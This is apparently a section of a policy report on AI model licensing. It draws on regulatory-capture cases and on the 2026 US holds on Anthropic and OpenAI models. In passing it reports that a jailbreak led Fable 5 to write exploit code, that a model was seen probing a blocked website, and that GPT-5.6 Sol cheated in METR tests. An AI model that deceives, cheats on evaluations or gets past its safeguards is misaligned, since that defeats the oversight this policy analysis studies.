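The possibility of withdrawal should affect the original decision. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) analyzes products that people keep learning about once they are in use, and that can be withdrawn after enough bad news. It concludes that governments should grant authorization leniently whenever they require it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) adds that when an activity is costly to undo, the regulator may do better to commit in advance not to reopen the case. That promise would be reckless for frontier models, because so much of the evidence arrives late. A better response is to make withdrawal easier, for example with the standby version.

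These arguments fail for open weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A ban on further use would mainly affect those who obey it, and if the developer published a safer version, a malicious user would have no reason to switch.

In the worked example, suppose the harm of 1,000 from a dangerous model builds up evenly over two years of use, and the regulator discovers the danger after one month. If the developer runs the model on its own servers and withdraws it then, the harm is about 42. For a model that passed the test, the expected harm is 2.3 percent of 42, or about 1, so a benefit of 10 justifies approval. Open weights cannot be withdrawn, so their expected harm is still 23, and the regulator should refuse the release.

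That advantage depends on the harm being gradual and on somebody noticing it. If a model could cause a catastrophe in its first week, or hide what it was doing, withdrawal would come too late even for a model on the developer's servers. In that case, the regulator should apply the stricter standard to both.

For models whose harm would be gradual, a regulator could require several months of use on the developer's servers before the developer publishes the weights. Many ordinary faults would appear while the developer could still correct them. This period would reveal much less about what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so the regulator would have to test modified versions itself before allowing publication.

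## Keeping the regulator competent and independent

Licensing moves the decision to accept a risk from the developer to an official, who doesn't share in the model's profits and so lacks the most obvious reason to approve a dangerous model. But officials have budgets, superiors and careers to think about, and they depend on companies for much of what they know. American regulators of aircraft, drugs and reactors have approved things they should have refused, sometimes because they missed a danger and sometimes despite knowing about it. Official investigations have documented several of these cases.

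### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave a false reading of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's new, larger engines affected its stability, and had designed it to rely on a single sensor.

The most detailed account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Much of it concerns the Boeing employees who checked the design on behalf of the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, which he called "catastrophic", while FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond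 within four seconds. At least four of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said the rules didn't require it to share the documents recording the result.

In 2013 one of these employees also agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to closer scrutiny during certification and more pilot training. Training mattered to Boeing because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator sessions, and Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191. In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the plane's tail at low speed. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after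 the first crash.

The FAA was poorly placed to catch any of this. Its Boeing oversight office had just 47 employees, according to the trade publication World of Aviation. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that the agency didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

The FAA missed the danger when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, although people at Boeing had seen strong signs of it. In December 2018, after the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. It still let the plane fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later.

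The estimate makes the decision look worse than it was, because it covers the fleet's whole life and officials expected a fix long before the end of it. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over an assumed 30 years, the chance of one in any three months would be about 12 percent. It would be much lower while airlines had few of the planes. But even a 1 percent chance would far exceed the one-in-a-billion standard for a single cause of catastrophic failure.

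The House committee called the FAA's conduct regulatory capture and cited cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, including one about lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. Boeing and the FAA replied that the certification had complied with the rules, and the inspector general agreed that they had followed the established process. An AI regulator could also follow its procedure exactly and approve a dangerous model if the procedure doesn't require the developer's staff to report their concerns.

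### Aduhelm

In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, against the advice of its outside experts. The drug's maker, Biogen, had stopped two final-stage trials in March 2019 after an independent committee judged them unlikely to succeed. Biogen then argued that further analysis of the data could show a benefit, and the FDA formed a working group with the company to investigate.

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, reports that the FDA and Biogen, the drug's maker, had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges within a year. Nobody knows the full number, because the FDA kept no clear record of the informal ones. FDA staff and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the outside advisers. FDA staff drafted one of its paragraphs and then asked Biogen to move it into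 the company's own section.

The FDA's statisticians objected that the trial data for Biogen's Alzheimer's drug were inconsistent, and none of the 11 advisers recommended approval. In April 2021 a council of senior FDA experts also reacted unfavorably. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, which allowed it to rely on a surrogate endpoint, in this case the removal of plaque from the brain. It never asked the advisers about this option, and three of them resigned after the approval. The FDA initially approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only on people in the early stages. It gave the company until 2029 to finish a trial confirming that the drug helped.

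The FDA accepted this risk after its own staff and advisers had told it how weak the evidence was. An internal review found the early contacts with Biogen appropriate for a disease with so few treatments, but found their extent unusual and the joint document a mistake. The FDA's reliance on plaque also looks less unreasonable in hindsight, because in September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that a similar drug, lecanemab, had slowed patients' decline in a large trial. That does not show that Aduhelm worked, and the FDA didn't have the result when it decided.

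Other institutions limited the consequences of Aduhelm's approval. Several major medical centers declined to offer the drug, and Medicare agreed to pay for it only in approved studies. Biogen had estimated that revenue from the drug could peak at $18 billion a year, but it earned $3 million in 2021. A frontier model approved on equally weak evidence could reach millions of people before anyone outside the agency had examined it.

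The case also shows a problem with working with developers early, as AI regulators are often advised to do. FDA officials who had spent a year helping to rescue an application then had to judge it. Agreeing on the tests early, as in *Certified Safe*, is sensible, but a different team should make the final decision.

### Davis-Besse

In 2001, after the discovery of a cracked tube at another reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of similar plants to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. Inspection required a shutdown. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when the plant had to shut down for refueling anyway. The NRC drafted a shutdown order but then compromised on mid-February.

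With the reactor off, the company found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the six-inch steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water. Engineers had not designed the lining to withstand that pressure, and it had begun to bulge. If it had broken and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

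The NRC missed the corrosion. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, inspectors at the plant had seen signs of it, such as acid deposits on the lid, but didn't know what they meant and didn't fully report them. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

The NRC did know that tubes might be cracked, and it accepted the risk for about six more weeks. GAO's consultants found that the agency had underestimated the risk, and even the flawed estimate exceeded the levels the agency generally accepted. The NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, so it used guidance meant for license changes. It didn't explain its decision for more than a year, and GAO said it couldn't judge whether the decision had been reasonable because the agency had written so little down.

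The NRC's inspector general concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances. ENR, a construction-industry magazine, reports that the agency's chairman, Richard Meserve, sharply criticized that conclusion. In its reply to GAO, the NRC (2004) complained that the draft report lacked a balanced perspective.

The inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant worked on site and still didn't recognize the significance of what they saw. Similarly, an inspector based at an AI company might see in a log that a model tried to reach a blocked website a few hundred times and assume it was a software fault. Inspectors need specialists they can call and a rule requiring them to report anything unusual they can't explain.

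### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

More recently the NRC has come under pressure from the White House. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). It accuses the agency of guarding against the most remote risks while ignoring the harm of doing without nuclear power, including the risks of other energy sources, such as pollution. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The familiar complaint that regulators wrongly refuse approval has some force here, although construction caused most of the delay at the two new reactors in Georgia.

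Besides setting deadlines, the order requires staff cuts, though the offices that license new reactors may grow. It reduces the agency's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law allows. The NRC must also consider economic and national-security benefits in its licensing decisions, and must rewrite its rules with the White House budget office and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting program. In *How Trump's Nuclear EO Has Transformed The NRC*, Clark (2026) calls the reform the most sweeping in a generation.

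The NRC charges applicants by the hour, which the order argues rewards delay. A less noticed provision therefore enforces the new deadlines by capping the fees the agency can recover. This gives the NRC a financial reason to stop asking questions as a review nears the cap. Suppose the cap covers 10,000 hours of review, and an engineer notices a possible flaw after 9,800. The NRC can charge for only 200 more hours, and then has to find the money elsewhere or drop the question.

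In June 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the commission whose term ran until 2029. By law, a president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said that Trump had given no cause.

These changes make the NRC more likely to miss or accept a danger, though nobody has shown that it has done so because of them. An agency with fewer reviewers and a smaller advisory committee will overlook more, and commissioners who have seen a colleague lose his job may hesitate to refuse a reactor the president wants. If the old reviews wasted as much effort as the order claims, the NRC could still review reactors faster without making them less safe, but it may take decades of reactor operation to find out.

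### Where an AI regulator would find its experts

An AI regulator would start with less expertise than any of these agencies. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examine four proposals, including licensing, and ask who in government could enforce them and what standards they would use, since technical experts haven't agreed on any. Most people who understand frontier models well work for the developers, which can pay several times a senior federal salary. Developers can also offer more computing power and the chance to work on unreleased models.

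The number of specialists a regulator needs depends largely on its rules for modified models. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten developers each release a new version every seven weeks, or about 74 versions a year in total. If a full review occupies five specialists for ten weeks, and each specialist works 45 weeks a year, the agency needs about 80 specialists for reviews alone. If it fully reviews only one version in four and treats the rest as minor modifications, it needs about 20. An understaffed agency would therefore be tempted to call a major change a minor one.

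A regulator with too few experts asks the developer to explain the test results, suggest the next test and perhaps run it. The developer can benefit from this without lying. Boeing's staff knew much more than the FAA did about MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, and the agency's questions depended on what Boeing's staff chose to emphasize.

Supporters of licensing reply that governments can hire good people if they try. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release and designed its own hacking exercises. The AI Now Institute quotes a proposal by Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell for an agency with the FDA's authority and the technical depth of a specialized internet body. It would employ psychologists and sociologists as well as programmers. A legislature could exempt such an agency from normal pay scales and guarantee it computing power. If it does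 neither, the license will probably work mainly against dangers that the developer has already found and disclosed.

### How companies influence the people who regulate them

Companies usually influence policy by means other than bribery. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies do this. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which issues policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned information management. The experts' main worry was that the result would be weak regulation or none. These are informed opinions, not measurements of how much influence companies have.

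In a licensing regime, setting the agenda would mean deciding which dangers the official tests cover. A developer might push for thorough tests of biological knowledge, where its safeguards are strong, and call tests for deception too immature to use. The developer might be right, which makes its influence hard to resist. Similarly, Biogen helped write the document that the FDA's advisers used to learn about its drug, and Boeing chose wording that made MCAS sound familiar.

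The AI Now Institute adds that licensing could distract from governments' existing enforcement powers. Consumer-protection officials or prosecutors may hesitate to take action over a model that a specialist agency has declared safe. A statute can reduce this problem by stating that approval is no defense against claims under other laws.

Companies and politicians can also press the regulator to refuse approval. A developer may urge it to look harder at a competitor's model, and a government may want to punish a company that has criticized it. Officials can easily present a refusal made for either reason as caution, because every frontier model has some unresolved risk they can cite. Any order against a single company, like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, will raise suspicion of such motives unless the regulator publishes its evidence and would treat a similar model from another company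 the same way.

### Licenses that keep out competitors

The AI Now Institute quotes two critics, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation" that threatens American leadership in computing. This could happen if, for example, established firms turn the license to their advantage. Preparing an application costs large and small developers about the same. A $20 million application would take 2 percent of a $1 billion budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. A large firm may even welcome the expense, which is why some people were suspicious when Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023.

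Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that market concentration could make AI less safe. If licensing leaves only a few developers, many products will depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect all of them at once.

Supporters rightly point out that most start-ups build on other companies' models and would never need a license. Those that train frontier models already face costs far above $20 million. Approval could help a little-known developer, since customers would no longer have to rely on its reputation. These arguments are weaker for university laboratories, developers of open models and firms just above the threshold. Exempting them by size would miss some dangerous models, so the law should instead lower their costs, for instance by having the regulator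 run the standard tests itself and charge fees in proportion to revenue.

A testing requirement that only the largest companies' monitoring systems can satisfy would shut out all other developers, even if it did not name them. The regulator should publish draft requirements and let smaller developers and outside researchers suggest cheaper ways to achieve the same level of safety. If it rejects a suggestion, it should have to explain what danger the cheaper method would miss.

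### When the government wants its own firms to win

Some pressure to approve comes from the government itself. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) lists less dependence on foreign technology and support for the domestic industry among the aims of the reform order. The order also refers to American "dominance" in the global nuclear market. An AI regulator would hear the same arguments more often and more urgently, because governments consider frontier models important to military and economic power.

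A government instruction can reverse the regulator's decision, as the worked example from the previous section shows. The model had passed its tests, but its expected harm was 23 and its expected benefit was 10, so the regulator should have refused it. Now suppose the government tells the regulator to add 20 for staying ahead of a foreign rival. The expected benefit rises to about 29, and the regulator should approve the same model on the same evidence.

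The figure of 20 could be reasonable, because a country that falls behind may suffer harm and a refusal at home doesn't stop development abroad. But nobody outside the government can check the figure, especially if it rests on secret intelligence, and officials can raise it whenever they want an approval. It also ignores the possibility that the foreign government will relax its own rules in response, which would reduce the lead and increase the danger for both countries.

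Supporters of licensing point out that a careful regulator can help exports, because foreign buyers trust what it approves. The FAA lost some of that trust over the 737 MAX, which China, the European Union and Canada all grounded before it did. A foreign authority has less reason to protect the manufacturer, and its objections can embarrass the home regulator into acting. Foreign scrutiny helps only if other countries have competent AI regulators and the developer needs their markets, and it would do little about a model that a government wants for its own use.

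Elected leaders are entitled to decide that an advantage over a rival justifies a risk, but they should have to do so openly and under their own names. The law could limit the regulator to reporting what the evidence shows about safety and ordinary benefits. If the president still wants the model released, he could issue a written waiver with an expiry date and send a copy to Congress. The regulator would then have no reason to adjust its findings to suit the policy, and everyone could see who accepted the risk.

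### The remedies and their record

Fixed terms are the usual protection against political pressure, but Hanson's dismissal shows that they may offer little. In May 2025 the Supreme Court had already let Trump keep members of two other independent agencies out of office while they contested their dismissals. A fixed term still makes a dismissal more visible, but the designer of an AI agency shouldn't assume that the courts will enforce the term. It's safer to have career staff sign the technical findings and to require anyone who overrules them to do so in writing.

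Independent funding protects a regulator from annual budget fights, but each way of raising the money has side effects. Hourly fees may reward slow review, while the FDA's performance goals reward speed. An AI regulator could instead charge every frontier developer a yearly levy based on revenue, at a rate fixed by statute, so that its income wouldn't depend on how many models it reviewed or approved. A regulator's own leaders can still interrupt independent funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the central bank without an annual vote in Congress, but in 2025 its new leadership declined to request the next payment.

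Requiring a regulator to publish its reasons adds little work, and it would have helped in two of the four cases. Explaining the Davis-Besse delay at the time would have forced the NRC to defend a risk estimate above its own limits. The FDA failed to record many of its contacts with Biogen, and by August 2022 it was still working on changes its internal review had recommended in May 2021. An AI regulator should log every substantive contact with an applicant and publish its reasons on the day of the decision, including any dissent by its staff. It can withhold details that would help an attacker and give them to a congressional committee instead.

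Outside advisers help if officials ask them the right question and find it awkward to ignore the answer. The FDA usually follows its advisers, but with Aduhelm it changed the basis for approval without consulting them again. Making their advice binding would add a second veto. If an official and a panel would each approve a particular dangerous model half the time, and their judgments are independent, both will approve it a quarter of the time. If they face the same pressure or rely on the same misleading test result, both could approve it as often as half the time. Many AI experts own shares in developers or hope to work for them, so a panel may well share the agency's bias. The law should therefore exclude advisers with a financial stake and require the agency to consult the panel again if the basis for approval changes.

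The evidence on officials who move to industry is mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. In banking, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found more movement between regulators and industry when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks want people who know the rules and don't simply reward lenience. A long ban on working for developers after leaving the agency would also deter the specialists an AI regulator most needs. A paid break of about a year before joining a developer is a reasonable compromise, along with bans on owning developers' shares and handling a former employer's applications.

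Court review can correct a refusal made for bad reasons, but it does much less about a bad approval. A refused developer can sue, while people who fear harm from an approval often can't, because they have to show that it injures them in particular. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a challenge to the FDA's decisions on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it had no such injury. A regulator that expects lawsuits only from refused applicants has one more reason to approve. Anthropic's draft bill would add to this imbalance by requiring a judge's agreement before the government can halt a model. A statute could partly correct it by letting an inspector general refer a doubtful approval to an independent panel, which could suspend the approval while reviewing the evidence.

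Reform after a failure is slow. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General made 14 recommendations about the 737 MAX. The FAA accepted all of them, but the Inspector General's website still lists two as open. One of the two concerns the rule for adding new technology to existing aircraft models, which was central to the 737 MAX case. Congress acted sooner on delegation. In December 2020, it required the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on the agency's behalf, and it required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. An AI law should include both requirements from the start.

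Agency staff who raise safety concerns should also be protected. In an FAA staff survey that the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee obtained, 49 percent of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34 percent named fear of retribution as one reason colleagues didn't report them. An examiner who thinks a model is dangerous should be able to take the evidence to an inspector general before the agency approves the model.

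## What happened where governments held back AI models

In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to take an Anthropic frontier model off the market and an informal request to delay the public release of one from OpenAI. It did so even though no American law requires developers to get approval. China, India and the European Union have each tried something different.

| Case | What the authority did or can do | How long the hold lasted | Public criteria |
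|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5, June 2026 | Required an export license, after which the company shut the model off for everyone | 19 days | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Asked the company to start with about 20 partners | 13 days | None |
| China, since August 2023 | Reviews AI services before they open to the public | Varies, often months | Yes, mostly about content |
| India, March 2024 | Told platforms to get permission for undertested models | The rule itself lasted 14 days | None |
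| European Union, since August 2026 | Can demand changes or withdrawal | No wait before release | Yes |

### From an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary order

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that spring on a planned executive order, and that an early draft would have made government review mandatory.

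The draft order had become voluntary by May, when officials were comparing the plan to the FDA's drug reviews. It would have given agencies access to a new model for up to 90 days. The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then canceled it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against the order overnight. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" getting in the way of America's lead over China.

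On June 2, he signed a very similar order, Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance.

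The lobbying firm BGR called the shorter window a minor win for the industry, though some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. But BGR thought Trump had signed practically the same document he had rejected in May.

The framework is what this report calls voluntary testing, and officials can't block a model when the 30 days end. The framework covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon or that deceives its users would qualify only if it were also good at hacking. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to the best models is commercially valuable.

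Lawyers at Ropes & Gray warned that a voluntary scheme with enough participants tends to become a standard that everyone has to meet. They also noted that developers might not know in advance whether the scheme covered their models, and that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually gets one when federal agencies set standards.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

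Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organizations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the information reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

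On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had so far provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Because the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, it shut both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

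On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted the organizations on an attached list and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, but not Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

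The government could stop a model within hours, faster than most approval regimes could, but it had no deadline for deciding whether the stop was justified. Customers who relied on Fable 5 lost it without notice. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

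### How good was the evidence?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. On this account, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so shutting off Fable 5 did not reduce what they could do.

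The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Its comparison also covered only the tasks in the report, and on June 12 officials couldn't rule out that the technique would work on others. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits flaws better than any other model, so a broader jailbreak could have exposed much more dangerous abilities. The administration says Anthropic didn't respond seriously when Amazon raised the concern. A pause of a few days to investigate would have been easy to defend, but keeping Fable 5 off the market for 19 days is harder to justify unless the government had evidence it didn't disclose.

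Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said the job belonged to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). He didn't explain what CAISI had found before the letter went out. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

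Testing before release had not prevented the problem. Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers found their technique within three days of the launch. If the technique was harmless, as Anthropic says, the testers may have missed nothing important. But the episode shows how quickly outsiders can find something that official testers missed during a long test.

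In response to the report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. The change therefore clearly inconvenienced users and improved safety only slightly, at least against this technique.

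A more useful result may be the scoring system for jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could discover it.

Based on Anthropic's tests, the Amazon technique would score very low on the scale's first criterion. A public authority could use a scale like this to decide when to suspend a model, but it would have to set the thresholds itself, because the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would apply to.

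### The legal basis and the lawsuit

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

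The law firm Mayer Brown sees problems with both the target and the reach of the order. Earlier rules had treated a model's weights as controlled technology, but never the model itself. Commerce had also said, in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department didn't already have it. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner in the world. The firm accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

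Even if the order was lawful, export control is a poor substitute for a license. It restricts only foreigners, so if Anthropic could have verified nationality, Fable 5 could have stayed available to every American, including criminals. Reddie adds that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions. Export control therefore works better on a model its developer can already switch off than on a release nobody can reverse.

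Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). The case was still pending when the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Courts usually dismiss challenges to orders that have been withdrawn, so a ruling on the department's authority became unlikely.

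Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied and negotiated. A developer that will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has good reason not to fight them in court. When an authority has broad discretion, the companies that know most about how it uses that power may therefore rarely challenge it legally.

### A private letter with lasting conditions

Kessler confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications for export licenses, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. Imposing the license requirement therefore involved fewer agencies than considering an application under it would have. Consulting the other departments first would have taken time in an emergency, but the government could have consulted them in the days after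 it sent the letter.

When Lutnick lifted the controls, he said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give designated agencies early access to test its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for the tests. These conditions are sensible, and a licensing law might well include them. But Congress hadn't approved them, they bound only one company, and an official could decide privately whether the company had met them.

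Members of both parties objected at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was being made through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

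He also told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the process in the June order. His remark made sharing models less voluntary in practice. A developer could still legally decline, but it had just seen that Commerce could limit a model's distribution after release.

It is unclear whether the order was political. The administration and Anthropic had been in open conflict for months. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. A judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the administrative record behind those actions "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). When Trump signed the June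 order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that involving the government in choosing trusted partners could invite its use against companies in conflict with the administration.

Some evidence also suggests the motive wasn't political. The warning came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models. Commerce restored both models in less than three weeks, and the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the motive was political. The suspicion would have been much easier to test if officials had published what they had found on June 12, even without the technical details.

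### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick exempted some Mythos 5 users, OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 series, whose most capable model is Sol. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the government had asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners. Officials approved each of the roughly 20 partners individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). In a staff memo quoted in Park's *The Federal Gate*, Sam Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

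CAISI evaluated GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. OpenAI began releasing the model to the public on July 9, after the administration agreed. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman said Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the process. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

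In practice this was model approval with a staged release. It took only 13 days from preview to public release, though OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. It also suited the problem better than the order against Anthropic, because the government acted before the public had access and nobody lost a service they already used. But neither the tests nor the reasons for approval became public, so outsiders can't tell whether the review found anything OpenAI had missed.

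The reported concerns included the model's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity, but not the cheating that METR had found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers may have discussed the cheating privately. But the framework then under development focused on hacking ability, and a review with that focus is more likely to address dangerous skills than a model's tendency to misbehave.

OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't become the default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders, but accepted it as the quickest way to a broad release. Two weeks earlier, the government had shown with Fable 5 what might happen to a company that released a model without its agreement. Altman also confirmed that he was discussing a possible government stake in OpenAI. If the government took a stake, the officials who decide when OpenAI may release a model would work for one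 of its shareholders, a more direct conflict of interest than any in the drug, aircraft or reactor cases.

### The framework and the White House Accord since August

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the beginning of August and discussed it with several large companies on August 4. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), but the White House did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework is not classified, but the benchmark and the threshold for covered models are. An official said the government didn't have to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

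Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the government published the benchmark's questions, developers could train their models on them, and attackers might learn which skills worry officials most. But publishing the procedure wouldn't help a hacker, and developers need to know whom to contact, how long a review takes and what happens if they disagree with the result. Secrecy also favors the companies involved in the discussions. A smaller developer can't prepare for a threshold it doesn't know, and may not learn that its model is covered until it is ready to release it.

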